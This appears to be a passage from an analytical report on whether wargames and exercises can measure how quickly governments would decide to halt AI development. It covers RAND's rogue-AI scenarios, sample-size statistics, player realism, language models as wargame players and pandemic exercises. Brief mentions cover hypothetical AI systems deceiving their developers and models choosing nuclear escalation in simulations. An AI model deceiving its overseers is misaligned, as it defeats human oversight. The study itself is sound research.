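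The meeting is also only a small part of the work. RAND's players discuss courses of action that their staffs have supposedly already prepared. In a real government, officials would first have to draft those options, ask lawyers whether they were legal and find out which agency could carry them out. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, a RAND study of games with few fixed rules, wrote that such games cannot adequately represent the staff work of a national crisis and can rarely follow a crisis from beginning to end.

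Suppose staff work and legal clearance take two days and the meeting takes 50 minutes. Timing only the meeting would measure less than 2% of the total. If better facilitation halved the meeting, the government would save 25 minutes.

### From turns to months

A game with turns can still place a decision within a range of simulated time. Let L be the length of a turn in the story, and suppose the trigger comes at the start of the first turn. If the players order a halt in turn k, then k − 1 turns have already passed and turn k has not yet ended. The decision time T therefore lies within these limits:

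(k − 1)L ≤ T ≤ kL

If the game ends after m turns without a halt, it gives only a lower bound. The players would have needed more than mL, and might never have ordered a halt at all. With three-month turns, the possible results look like this:

| Result of the game | Decision time in the story |
|---|---|
| Halt in turn 1 | 0 to 3 months |
| Halt in turn 2 | 3 to 6 months |
| Halt in turn 3 | 6 to 9 months |
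| No halt in six turns | More than 18 months, or never |

In the first row, a President who signs the order on the first afternoon looks the same as one who signs it on day 89. The facilitator could ask the President's player for an exact date, but the answer would be a guess about how long the paperwork takes.

The range is wider if the trigger arrives at an unknown point during a turn. If a warning sign appears sometime in turn 2 and the halt comes sometime in turn 3, the two events could be as little as a day apart, at the end of one turn and the start of the next, or nearly six months apart. If the turns differ in length, the limits come from adding up the turns played. For example, a halt in a one-month third turn, after turns of three months and two months, would have taken between five and six months.

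Running a game more times doesn't narrow the range. If 20 groups all order a halt in the first three-month turn, their average decision time could still be anywhere from zero to three months. If half of them wait until the second turn, the average is between one and a half and four and a half months, which is still a three-month range.

Leaving out the runs that never reached a halt also makes decisions look much faster than they were. For example, in four hypothetical runs with three-month turns, two groups order a halt in the first turn, one does so in the second, and the fourth plays six turns without stopping. The average for the three groups that halted is between one and four months. Including the fourth group raises the average to at least five and a quarter months, with no upper limit.

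All of these limits apply to decisions in the game's story. They would be evidence about a real government only if the game's pace resembled the real pace, which is what an observer would be trying to find out.

Robot Insurgency sets no limits on how long a decision to halt AI development would take. Its players didn't face that decision, so the absence of a halt in all four runs doesn't mean that deciding on one takes longer than a week.

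### How much can a few runs show?

Even when players are free to order a halt, a handful of runs can't say much about how often they would. Suppose that none of n runs ends in a halt, and let p be the chance of a halt in any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no halts is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

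p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a halt | 95% upper bound on the chance of a halt per run |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 7% |

Even if players ordered a halt in about half of all runs, an observer would see no halt in four runs about one time in 20. To bring the upper bound on the halt rate down to 1%, organisers would need 299 runs without a halt.

These figures are illustrative. The numbers of runs match those of Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Intelligence Rising, but players in the first two were not given a decision about a halt. The closest result from Intelligence Rising is the facilitators' finding that no team delayed deploying an AI system over safety concerns, but delaying deployment is a different decision from halting development.

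The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. The same facilitators may run many sessions, and players may have read or heard about earlier ones. If 43 runs contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper bound is 26% rather than 7%. More runs also can't remove an error that all of them share. If the rules reward whichever team builds advanced AI first, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of how people behave under those rules, which may differ from how they would behave in a real decision.

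Small samples would be a problem for measured times too. Suppose RAND timed four similar groups and all of them decided within 40 minutes. A fifth similar group would have a one in five chance of being the slowest. Even after ten runs, the next group would have a one in 11 chance, or about 9%, of being slower than all the others. The slowest group so far is therefore a poor guide to the longest delay a government should plan for.

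Parson considered generalising too confidently from small samples one of the two most basic risks of such games, along with bias. Each run is complicated, and much of what happens in it would not happen again, but players remember it vividly and so become too sure of its lessons. Parson added that real experience may be no better, since leaders also draw confident conclusions from a few memorable crises.

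The order against Fable 5 was decided quickly, but it is a single case. By the same arithmetic, one such case is compatible with a chance of only 5% that the next decision will be as quick. Even that figure assumes that the next case resembles this one, and an order to stop a training run might not.

### What the games can show instead

RAND does not present its exercises as forecasts. Girven writes that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of a scenario, but they hope to use those trends to judge which policies are best. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, also says that wargames in general don't predict the outcome of a crisis but can help explain how and why players reached one.

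Mistaking a game for a forecast can be dangerous. Parson cites a US Air Force wargame whose director concluded that the United States could use nuclear weapons on selected military targets and force concessions from the Soviet Union without starting a general nuclear war.

Parson's chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?", also from 1996, considers four uses of games: running experiments, instructing decision-makers, producing new ideas and combining knowledge from different fields. According to *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), a blog post that summarises the chapter, he thought games were unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can't easily repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He thought they were most valuable for producing new ideas. Measuring decision time would be an experiment, the use he doubted most. Smith and colleagues cite the same chapter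 to support their own exploratory use of games.

Elizabeth Bartels, who designs national security games, wrote in *War on the Rocks* in 2017 that games can answer only some questions, and that nobody should expect one to credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. Her 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, divides policy games into four kinds according to what their organisers want to learn.

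A system exploration game shows how people think about a poorly understood problem, and RAND's American sessions mostly fit this description. An alternative conditions game changes part of the situation to test whether players decide differently. The AI Futures Project did this when it made first the American government and then the Chinese one unusually worried about AI. An innovation game is used to find new options, such as the "no-regret" steps that players proposed in Robot Insurgency. An evaluation game tests an existing plan, and RAND could run one by giving future players a ready-made response to criticise.

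None of these four kinds produces a number of days that a government could put in its plans. Although a game can't supply the length of each step, exploration can show which steps have to wait for others, which greatly affects the total time. For example, it can show whether players are willing to start consulting before they have finished verifying. In Robot Insurgency, players were already discussing a broad shutdown of machines in the first turn, before they knew who had attacked. That suggests they thought some drastic measures did not require attribution, even though they wanted it before choosing how to treat China.

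Games can also show which obstacles recur. Players in all four runs doubted that the government could shut down so many machines. If the runs were independent, the 95% lower bound on how often that doubt arises would be 47%, so it would probably come up in about half of further runs or more. Players also disagreed in every run about who was responsible, but that is less informative because the designers had hidden the answer.

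Some discoveries made in games are useful because people can check them outside the game. Parson retells a story from the economist Thomas Schelling about an exercise on a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. A military planner realised during play that Tehran had about ten times as much jet fuel as anyone had thought, because households cooked with kerosene, which aircraft could also burn. The planners could then find out how much kerosene there was without running another game.

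The same approach could work for decision time. If a player objects that no President would sign an order before the Justice Department had reviewed it, the organisers can ask the department's lawyers how long such reviews have taken. They can also use the discussion after the game, which Parson considered essential, to ask former officials whether a week is a realistic time to trace a cyberattack. The answers would be expert estimates or historical records, and the game would show which ones to collect.

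Comparing two versions of a game is the closest these exercises could come to measuring delay. Suppose groups with an agreed threshold for action order a halt in turn 2, and groups without one do so in turn 4. If each turn represents three months, the first groups take three to six months to decide and the second take nine to 12, so the threshold saves three to nine months of game time. Game time is artificial, but both versions use the same clock, so its distortions are less likely to explain the difference.

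A comparison of two versions of a game can also work with few runs. Suppose RAND randomly gave a response plan to four of eight groups, and all four with the plan finished before any of the others. If the plan made no difference, this would happen by chance only one time in 70. Four runs of a single version, by contrast, would give very little information about how long a decision takes.

Organisers often lack the time even for that. Parson had wanted his climate players to make the same decisions twice under different conditions, but he dropped the idea because the agenda was full. He later considered this a serious weakness, since he had nothing to compare the results with. The AI Futures Project's two games about a pause can be compared, but each was run only once. If the change of roles made no difference and one of the two games was going to end in a pause, there was a 50% chance that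 it would be the one with the worried American government.

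## Do players decide as real officials and executives would?

Even a game that timed decisions perfectly would show only how its players decide, and most of them have never held the jobs they are playing. In experiments with nuclear wargames, experience affected people's choices less than one might expect. But those experiments didn't time the choices, and none of them was about halting AI. The conditions of play may matter more than the players' careers, because nobody in a game risks losing an election, a company or a life.

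### Who the players were

RAND divides the 50 players in Robot Insurgency into "principals," the most senior current and former officials, and "staff," the other officials.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
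| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only seven of the 50 players (14%) were principals, although everyone played one. Smith and colleagues report that principals played roles they knew from direct experience in just two of the four runs. The former officials included deputy secretaries, who rank just below the department heads who sit on the real committee.

RAND also chose players partly for their connection with AI. It first looked for officials whose current or last office worked on AI policy, then widened the search to agencies that AGI might affect and policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. In a real crisis, the President would have to work with whoever was already in office, such as the Treasury Secretary, whether or not they knew about AI. Someone who has never thought about rogue AI might need days of briefing before believing the warning, so RAND's players were probably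 quicker to accept it than a real committee would be.

Intelligence Rising drew even more heavily on people who already worried about AI. Five of its 43 games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Another 19 were for university courses, training courses or student groups, and only four were for AI companies. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that players tended to be young, well educated, fairly affluent, and from Europe or North America.

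Players who worry about AI safety would probably stop a dangerous project sooner than a typical chief executive. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, which the facilitators think might reflect the players' own views or a cynical bid for influence. But the teams playing companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. The online version of the game set formal conditions for each team to win and for everybody to lose, and players who wanted to win may have put their own worries aside. Real executives have commercial reasons to do the same, so the players' behaviour could be realistic even though few of them had run a company.

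This evidence comes from three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper about it. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also been exchanging lessons for years, so their accounts don't independently confirm one another.

The facilitators recall that players sometimes paused AI development before reaching AGI and that this often prevented a catastrophe, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". This is compatible with the finding that no team delayed deploying an AI system over safety concerns, because a team can pause development without holding back a finished system. But readers can't tell from the paper how many teams paused or how long they argued first.

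### How the conditions of play could change decision time

Players probably give drastic orders too quickly because they face no real consequences. John Emery suggested in 2021 that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames are more likely to end in escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the ethical consequences of a conflict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses his hypothesis in designing a military simulation. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios when nobody has used them in war since 1945, and points to politics, which the scenarios tend to leave out.

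A halt would be politically difficult too. A real President who ordered one might cause a stock market crash and spend the rest of the term defending the decision, while for a player the game ends after two hours. But players also avoid the consequences of waiting. If they ask for another week of tests, they won't have to face the families of people who die during it. Pretend stakes could therefore make players both less cautious and less hurried, and the nuclear games only suggest that the loss of caution is the larger effect.

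Playing without staff and lawyers more clearly shortens a decision, though a missing specialist could occasionally lengthen it. For example, players might argue for 20 minutes about whether the President has the power to close a data centre, when a government lawyer might have settled it in two minutes.

Briefings in the games are also unusually helpful. In Robot Insurgency, nobody in the room has evidence that contradicts the expert's account. Real officials might hear from two agencies that disagree and a developer that denies everything. Some evidence suggests that confidence makes people bolder. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) put teams in a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams learned that their cyber weapons could probably disable the enemy's nuclear command system, some that the enemy could probably disable theirs, some both and some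 neither.

Fear of their own weakness gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their cyber weapon was more dangerous because it encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. American players in the CSIS games about cyberattacks were also bolder when intelligence agencies were sure who was responsible. If the same is true of AI, a briefing that removes doubt will lead to a faster decision than the mixed evidence a government is likely to get.

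League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also write that games give players a strong bias toward action that "runs contrary to reality". People who have set aside an afternoon for a game tend to want something to happen, so a player acting as Defense Secretary is unlikely to recommend waiting for the next report. This probably makes government players decide to halt sooner than real officials would. But it could make players who run AI companies slower to stop, because building the next model may seem more exciting.

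Knowing that the current turn is the last can also distort players' decisions, and in a two-turn exercise this could affect half of the game. On the last turn, a President can order a halt without living through the recession, and a company can break a promise to stop without being caught.

Players often don't know one another, and the effect of this is harder to judge. Strangers may be too polite to obstruct a decision, whereas two real department heads might have been feuding for a year. But colleagues who trust each other can settle some things in a short phone call. Players can also struggle with their roles. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a President of one party to playing one of the other. Many players were also less comfortable playing China, and the facilitators doubted that those who felt confident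 played it more accurately.

More of these differences seem to shorten decisions than to lengthen them. If anyone timed a group's discussion, the result would therefore be more likely to underestimate than overestimate how long the same discussion would take in government. But nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, so we can't say how many hours or days to add.

### The facilitator's influence

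In an open-ended game, the facilitator can add or remove years of simulated time with a single ruling. Suppose the American team in Intelligence Rising nationalises an AI company to stop its research. One facilitator might let the takeover succeed at once. Another might rule that the company fights it in court until the next turn, two years later in the story. The players would have made the same decision equally fast in both games, but the research would stop two years later in the second.

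Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their facilitators differed in how they resolved nationalisations and decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. They acknowledge that they pushed the game's story in particular directions by designing and running it, both openly and without meaning to. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies lessons from wargaming to the grading of AI systems, takes up an older argument that adjudicators are the dominant players in a wargame.

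The direction of the bias depends on the facilitator's beliefs. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its facilitators became much more worried about an AI race over the years they ran the game. A worried facilitator might help a proposed halt succeed because it seems wise, or make it fail so that players learn how hard such agreements are.

RAND's facilitators can't change the scripted story, but they lead the discussion and can affect how long it lasts. Asking "Are we ready to make a recommendation?" will end an argument sooner than asking "What are we missing?" RAND could reduce this influence by giving every facilitator the same questions in the same order, or measure it by having two facilitators each run several sessions with similar groups.

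Schneider and colleagues removed the problem by having no adjudication. Their teams faced no live opponent, and the second scenario was the same whatever a team had done in the first. This let the researchers compare every team directly, but they could not see how players respond to the results of their own decisions.

### Do experts play differently?

Most wargames are run too few times, and vary too much, to show whether players decide as real officials and executives would. In 2018, *Next-generation wargames*, by Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, argued for combining wargames with experimental methods so that researchers could run the same game many times and change one thing. A 2022 article by Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider on wargames in international relations research made a related case. Schneider and colleagues draw on that article to argue that games can supply data on rare or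 future events and may resemble real decisions more closely than surveys do.

The largest test so far is an online game described in *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023). Three players, each running an imaginary country, compete for resources and territory over five rounds. Two of them have nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only high-yield weapons, and in another 216 they also had smaller or more specialised ones. The researchers recruited 1,275 players for the 425 games through a Berkeley laboratory, the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and other convenient routes. Software enforced the rules, so no facilitator could influence the results.

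Players with experience of national security work were about as likely to use nuclear weapons as other players, with estimated odds only 0.5% lower. But the standard error Reddie and Goldblum report implies a 95% range from 36% lower odds to 55% higher, so the two groups could easily differ by a moderate amount.

Two results hint at such a difference, but in opposite directions. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of using nuclear weapons first, though this result was only weakly significant. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that someone in the game would use a high-yield weapon by about 40%. Reddie and Goldblum tested several characteristics against several outcomes, so one or both of these results could be due to chance.

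The study also can't show how a Cabinet member would play. It classified players as experts based on what they said about their jobs and knowledge, and someone who once worked in national security may never have advised a president. Reddie and Goldblum cite work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer that found little quantitative evidence of gaps between elites and other people. Reddie's lecture slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, still list elite and non-elite play as a sampling issue for wargames.

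How the researchers asked the question made a clearer difference. Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey in which people read about a similar crisis and chose what to advise their leader. There, adding the specialised weapons made nuclear use significantly more likely. In the game, it raised the odds by only 2%, which could easily be chance. Excluding the final round, the increase was 24%, though this too was statistically insignificant. What people say they would do in a crisis may therefore differ from what they do when an opponent can respond, and including the last round may make the weapons' effect harder to detect.

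This is a problem for RAND's exercises, where no opponent reacts to the players' recommendations. In that respect the recommendations resemble survey answers, although two hours of argument with colleagues should make them more considered.

None of the published results covers how quickly players decided. But the online game recorded every move in every round, so Reddie and Goldblum could check whether players with national security experience used nuclear weapons in an earlier round than others did. A similar game about AI could record the round in which each player first voted to stop a training run. This would be a crude measure of decision time, but it would show whether experts and students differ.

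### The case for repeating games with varied groups

Defenders of experimental wargames don't require every player to be a real official or executive. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that well-designed games can be engaging and also produce a large pool of data for testing theories. If people with very different backgrounds keep making the same choice, their backgrounds are unlikely to be the reason for it.

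Schneider and colleagues recruited many players with long professional experience. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 people in 115 teams played their game at venues including the US Naval War College, MIT and Stanford, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Most of the players in Norway and Argentina were naval officers, and the Stanford session included Silicon Valley technologists. Of all players, 56% had at least 15 years' professional experience, while 18% were students or in entry-level jobs. Players also seem to have paid attention. In an online version of the game, 97.5% answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who were given the same scenario as a survey.

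Junior analysts' inexperience can't explain one finding from Robot Insurgency. Run 3 consisted almost entirely of analysts and run 4 of 11 officials, yet both groups doubted that the government could shut down so many machines.

But if varied groups react alike, the cause could still be something they all share, such as the script or RAND's preference for players connected with AI. Groups can also make the same decision at different speeds. Officials and students might all decide to isolate an infected data centre, but the students might take five minutes while the officials first spend an hour asking who owns it.

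Studying varied groups of analysts and officials would also reveal little about how executives decide. Someone who plays a company's leaders in the AI Futures Project's game doesn't answer to a board or investors, or hold a fortune in company shares. To learn whether these differences affect decisions, researchers would need to compare real executives with students playing the same role.

### Language models as players

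Language models could solve the shortage of players, at least in numbers. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* notes that generals and National Security Council members rarely have a day to spare for a game, and that Chinese or Russian players with government connections are even harder to find. It proposes that analysts use AI-generated players, including alongside human decision-makers.

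In a typical game of this kind, a program sends the model a description of its country, the crisis and what has happened so far. The model replies with a decision, either chosen from a menu or written in its own words. The program, a human or another model works out the result, adds it to the history and asks for the next move. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) discusses open-ended games, where players answer in their own words. These would suit a decision about halting AI because players could propose a partial halt that the designers hadn't listed.

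Models can play far more games than people can. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes an archive of 3,615 games about a dispute over Greenland, in which models played six roles for five rounds, for a total of 108,450 recorded actions. RAND ran Robot Insurgency at a rate of four games every two months, and at that rate 3,615 games would take about 150 years.

A model can also play just the opponent. For *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the National Security Institute at George Mason University had 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives face a Russia played by ChatGPT. The five-turn crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. RAND could likewise have a model play China, which nobody played in Robot Insurgency, so that American players would at least get an answer when they asked Beijing for help.

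A model's answer might not resemble Beijing's. Mather, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, told the trade publication SIGNAL Media that it is hard to know how well models can replicate human players, and much harder to know how well they can replicate an adversary. NSI's instructions required the model to weigh the influence of different Russian institutions and then give one response, which would not show any delay caused by arguments among those institutions.

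### How closely do models match people?

An early comparison of language models with human experts found a fairly weak match. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had both play the same two-move wargame. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The results also depended on which model played and on whether the researchers asked it to simulate a discussion among team members or just state the team's actions.

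Two of the weaknesses they found are especially bad for studying decision time. When a model wrote out the team's discussion, its imaginary members hardly interacted, although disagreement between colleagues is one of the main reasons human groups take long to decide. The models also couldn't account for players' backgrounds and personal preferences, so a researcher couldn't learn how principals differ from junior analysts by telling a model to play first one and then the other.

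Those models are now far out of date, but newer ones still behave very differently from one another and from one game to the next. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three models play nuclear crises, each announcing an intention before choosing an action. The actions of Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their announcements 72% to 75% of the time, while Gemini's did so only 50% of the time. In a game about a mutual halt, the choice of model could therefore determine whether promises to stop were credible enough for a deal.

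League and Dawson report that Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulated crises. They expected something similar when they had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides backed down without even a demonstration. In the third, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

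League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in other ways, such as using free-form moves instead of a menu. They acknowledge they can't yet tell whether escalation comes from the models or from the goals researchers give them. Panda and Reddie had attributed it to the models' training data, which they think contain far more about threats and deterrence than about backing down.

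In a game about halting AI, the wording of the goal could matter more than any evidence of danger in the scenario. A model playing the President might never stop AI development if told to preserve America's lead, but might stop it in the first turn if told to keep humans in control.

Even the language of the instructions can affect what a model decides. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) gave a model nine fixed rounds of an escalating conflict and asked it to decide the tenth, changing only the language. The title implies that the model was less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when asked in Japanese. A real Cabinet would be unlikely to reverse a decision about AI because its briefing was in a different language.

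Software faults can look like decisions as well. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that 86% of one model's active moves in one game were invalid, mostly because the model had returned nothing. The records did not distinguish these failures from real choices, and the researchers withdrew their claims about that model's strategy. In the Greenland archive, many games in Danish and Mandarin showed signs of synthetic records, so the main analysis used only the English ones. If a game about AI counted an empty reply as "no order this turn", a lost connection would look like a President choosing to wait, and with three-month turns it would add three months to the recorded decision time.

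In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, published in War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) object more generally that wargames played by language models provide data about language models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that models will never bring people's grudges, forgetfulness and personal loyalties to a game, and she considers these traits part of what makes wargames realistic.

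Cohen may be too confident about what models will never do, since a designer could give a model a grudge or delete part of its memory. But the designer would have to choose how strong to make the grudge and how much memory to delete. If a simulated Defense Secretary then held up a halt for a week, much of that delay would come from those choices.

### Can a model's decision time mean anything?

How quickly a model decides is almost no guide to how long a government would take. The model might reply in ten seconds on one computer and five on another, and it would probably give much the same answer. Other meetings and the need for sleep don't delay it. If the program moves the scenario forward three months, the model only reads that three months have passed.

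Another possible measure is the length of a model's reasoning, the intermediate text it may write before answering. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, compared six models in a guessing game and found that the amount of reasoning varied 4.5-fold between them, with little relation to success. If one model wrote 1,000 words before ordering a halt and another wrote 4,500, that wouldn't show that the second represented a slower or more careful government.

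Counting turns is slightly more informative. Suppose each turn adds one piece of evidence that an AI system is deceiving its developers, and a model orders a halt in the fourth turn. The result shows how much evidence that model needed under those instructions, but not how long the evidence would take to arrive, because the designer chose the length of a turn. The model also faces no penalty for waiting unless the rules impose one.

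Researchers could still use such runs to prepare better games for people. They could keep the history the same, as in the Japanese experiment, and change only whether the warning comes from the developer, a rival company or a government tester. If several different models required much more evidence when the warning came from a rival company, RAND could test that difference with eight human groups instead of using its limited sessions on dozens of possibilities. The human groups would have to confirm the result before anyone relied on it.

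AI models would also affect the decision directly if officials asked them for advice. League and Dawson think it increasingly likely that AI systems will inform national security decisions at every level. To measure the effect on speed, a game could give half of its human groups an AI adviser and record which groups settled on a recommendation first. The adviser might shorten the meeting by summarising the evidence in seconds, or lengthen it because players would have to decide how far to trust an AI's advice on whether to shut down AI.

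## Have exercises in other fields timed or foreseen real emergency decisions?

American nuclear power plants time emergency decisions in their exercises, and the results count toward the plants' safety ratings. Organisers of pandemic exercises have mostly not timed decisions, but two large exercises took place shortly enough before Covid-19 that their findings can be compared with what happened. Both exposed kinds of confusion that could slow a government down. Neither gave a good idea of how long the delays would last, partly because both started weeks into the simulated pandemic, after the earliest decisions.

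### Fifteen minutes to declare an emergency

Staff at a US nuclear power plant have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show that the plant has crossed an emergency action level, a threshold agreed in advance, such as a particular radiation reading. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. nostem's *Q69 — Emergency Plan / Primary Communicator / Notification Timing*, an exam question, tests whether staff know when the second period begins. The right answer is at classification, when someone assigns the event to an official category of emergency. One wrong answer is when the communicator finishes the notification form, which would leave out the time spent filling it in.

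The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the plants, uses these results in its drill and exercise performance indicator. As NEI, the industry's trade association, describes it, the indicator covers how accurately and promptly staff classify emergencies and notify authorities outside the plant. It also covers their recommendations for protecting the public, such as evacuation. The calculation uses the previous eight quarters:

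indicator = 100 × (actions done accurately and on time) ÷ (all opportunities to act)

If staff had 100 opportunities over two years and got 94 right, the plant would score 94%. The regulator looks more closely at plants that score below 90%.

In nuclear plant exercises, a fast answer counts as a failure if it is wrong. The NRC (2026) expects its inspectors to use the plant's procedures, the scenario and the industry's guideline to understand what counts as timely and accurate. The NRC has proposed relaxing a rule that treats one wrong entry on the notification form as a failure, even if the mistake might not affect how the authorities protect the public.

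These exercises can time decisions because the start and end are clear. The clock starts when instrument readings cross a threshold and stops when a designated person declares an emergency, without waiting for a committee, a court or a foreign government. The exercises also run in real time. In Two Moonshots, by contrast, RAND's players could not agree on whether the American company's system counted as AGI.

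Real emergencies count toward the same indicator. NRC staff called them "a true test" of a plant's ability to classify events and notify authorities, and argued that even declarations the plant later retracts should count. By the same reasoning, the order against Fable 5 is a valid example of a fast decision even though the government later lifted it.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2025) lists a separate indicator for whether emergency staff take part in nuclear plant drills, so the people being timed are largely those who would decide in a real emergency.

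But the indicator records only whether staff met the deadline. A declaration after two minutes counts the same as one after 14, so the score doesn't show how long the decision typically takes. Declaring an emergency is also different from shutting down the reactor, which automatic systems can do in seconds without anyone's approval. An AI company could set up similar automatic shutdowns for some warning signs, but a government's decision to halt development would involve many more people.

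### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spent four days rehearsing for a flu pandemic with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, tourists carry a new virus out of China, the first American case appears in Chicago, and forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

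Play started 47 days after that first case, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). By then, the health secretary had declared a public health emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. The designers wrote these decisions into the scenario beforehand, so the exercise couldn't show how long officials would have taken to make them.

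Players were unsure who was in charge. Federal pandemic plans gave the lead to HHS, but an older presidential directive gave it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes the disaster agency FEMA. HHS sent the National Security Council a briefing for senior leaders on the first day, and FEMA sent another on the second day with some different information. The two agencies' computer systems could not exchange information, so staff had to copy requests from one to the other by hand.

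Some decisions also had to wait for others. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that schools delay opening for six weeks. But many local authorities could decide for themselves, and states were less likely to follow the advice until they knew emergency federal money was coming. Chicago's health department estimated that closing the city's schools would cost roughly $40 million a week.

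On the first day of the exercise, federal health officials in New England asked on behalf of their states how to introduce crisis standards of care, the rules for treating patients when hospitals run short of staff or equipment. They still had no answer when the exercise ended on the fourth day, so the reply would have taken at least three days and could have taken three weeks. HHS acknowledges that some of the confusion was artificial. For example, officials struggled to work out which conference calls to join, but would probably have settled this by day 47 of a real pandemic.

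No official American review seems to compare the exercise with what happened in 2020, but some of its warnings can be checked. The confusion over leadership in the exercise was a good warning, since HHS led the federal response to Covid-19 only until mid-March 2020, when the White House gave FEMA the lead.

The warnings about money were less accurate. HHS wrote that emergency funding from Congress can often take more than two months from request to use, a figure based on past emergencies, not on the exercise. In 2020 the White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion on 24 February, and President Trump signed an $8.3 billion package 11 days later, on 6 March, though distributing the money took longer. HHS had also thought a nationwide emergency declaration was unlikely under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law. Trump issued one on 13 March.

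Crimson Contagion therefore predicted some kinds of delay but not their length. It also came too late to change much. HuffPost, citing a New York Times report, said the administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons, but the final after-action report is dated January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case of Covid-19.

### Exercise Cygnus

Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. Over 950 people from national and local government, the health service and prisons took part. The scenario was set in the seventh week of the country's response to a virus that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

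In Exercise Cygnus, players worked as far as possible where they would during a real pandemic, and used email and the telephone. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* says that meetings took place in real time and that players arranged most of them. But planners fixed the times of the four meetings of COBR, the government's national crisis committee. If a decision needed COBR's approval, players could not have made it before the next scheduled meeting, however quickly they agreed.

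The main decision in the exercise would also have been hard to time, because there was no agreed point at which it began or ended. On the first day, players decided to consider population-based triage, which means rationing scarce hospital care partly by patients' chances of benefiting from it. After the exercise, Public Health England still listed open questions about what should trigger this step, who should order it, and whether the decision should be national or local.

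Cygnus revealed some problems that returned in 2020. In the exercise, officials from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland felt left out of key decisions, such as releasing a stockpile of antiviral drugs, and Public Health England and the English health service gave the public conflicting messages. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes a lack of trust during the pandemic between the Prime Minister and some of the other nations' leaders, and rules so complicated that people struggled to know which applied to them.

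But Cygnus did not prepare ministers for the most important decision of March 2020, whether to lock down. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that no exercise in any of the four nations had tried out lockdowns, mass testing or mass contact tracing. Cygnus also gave players no chance to practise stopping the virus at the start.

By 13 March 2020, it was clear that infections were several times higher than earlier estimates. The UK government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The decision to lock down took ten days counting from the new estimate, or seven counting from the advisory restrictions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cites modelling in which an earlier lockdown led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

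Both figures leave out most of the delay. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the Inquiry's finding that by the time the governments first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was too late to avoid one. An exercise that opened with ministers discussing a lockdown would have missed the weeks when it wasn't on the agenda. An AI exercise has the same problem if it opens with an expert telling the Cabinet that a model is dangerous.

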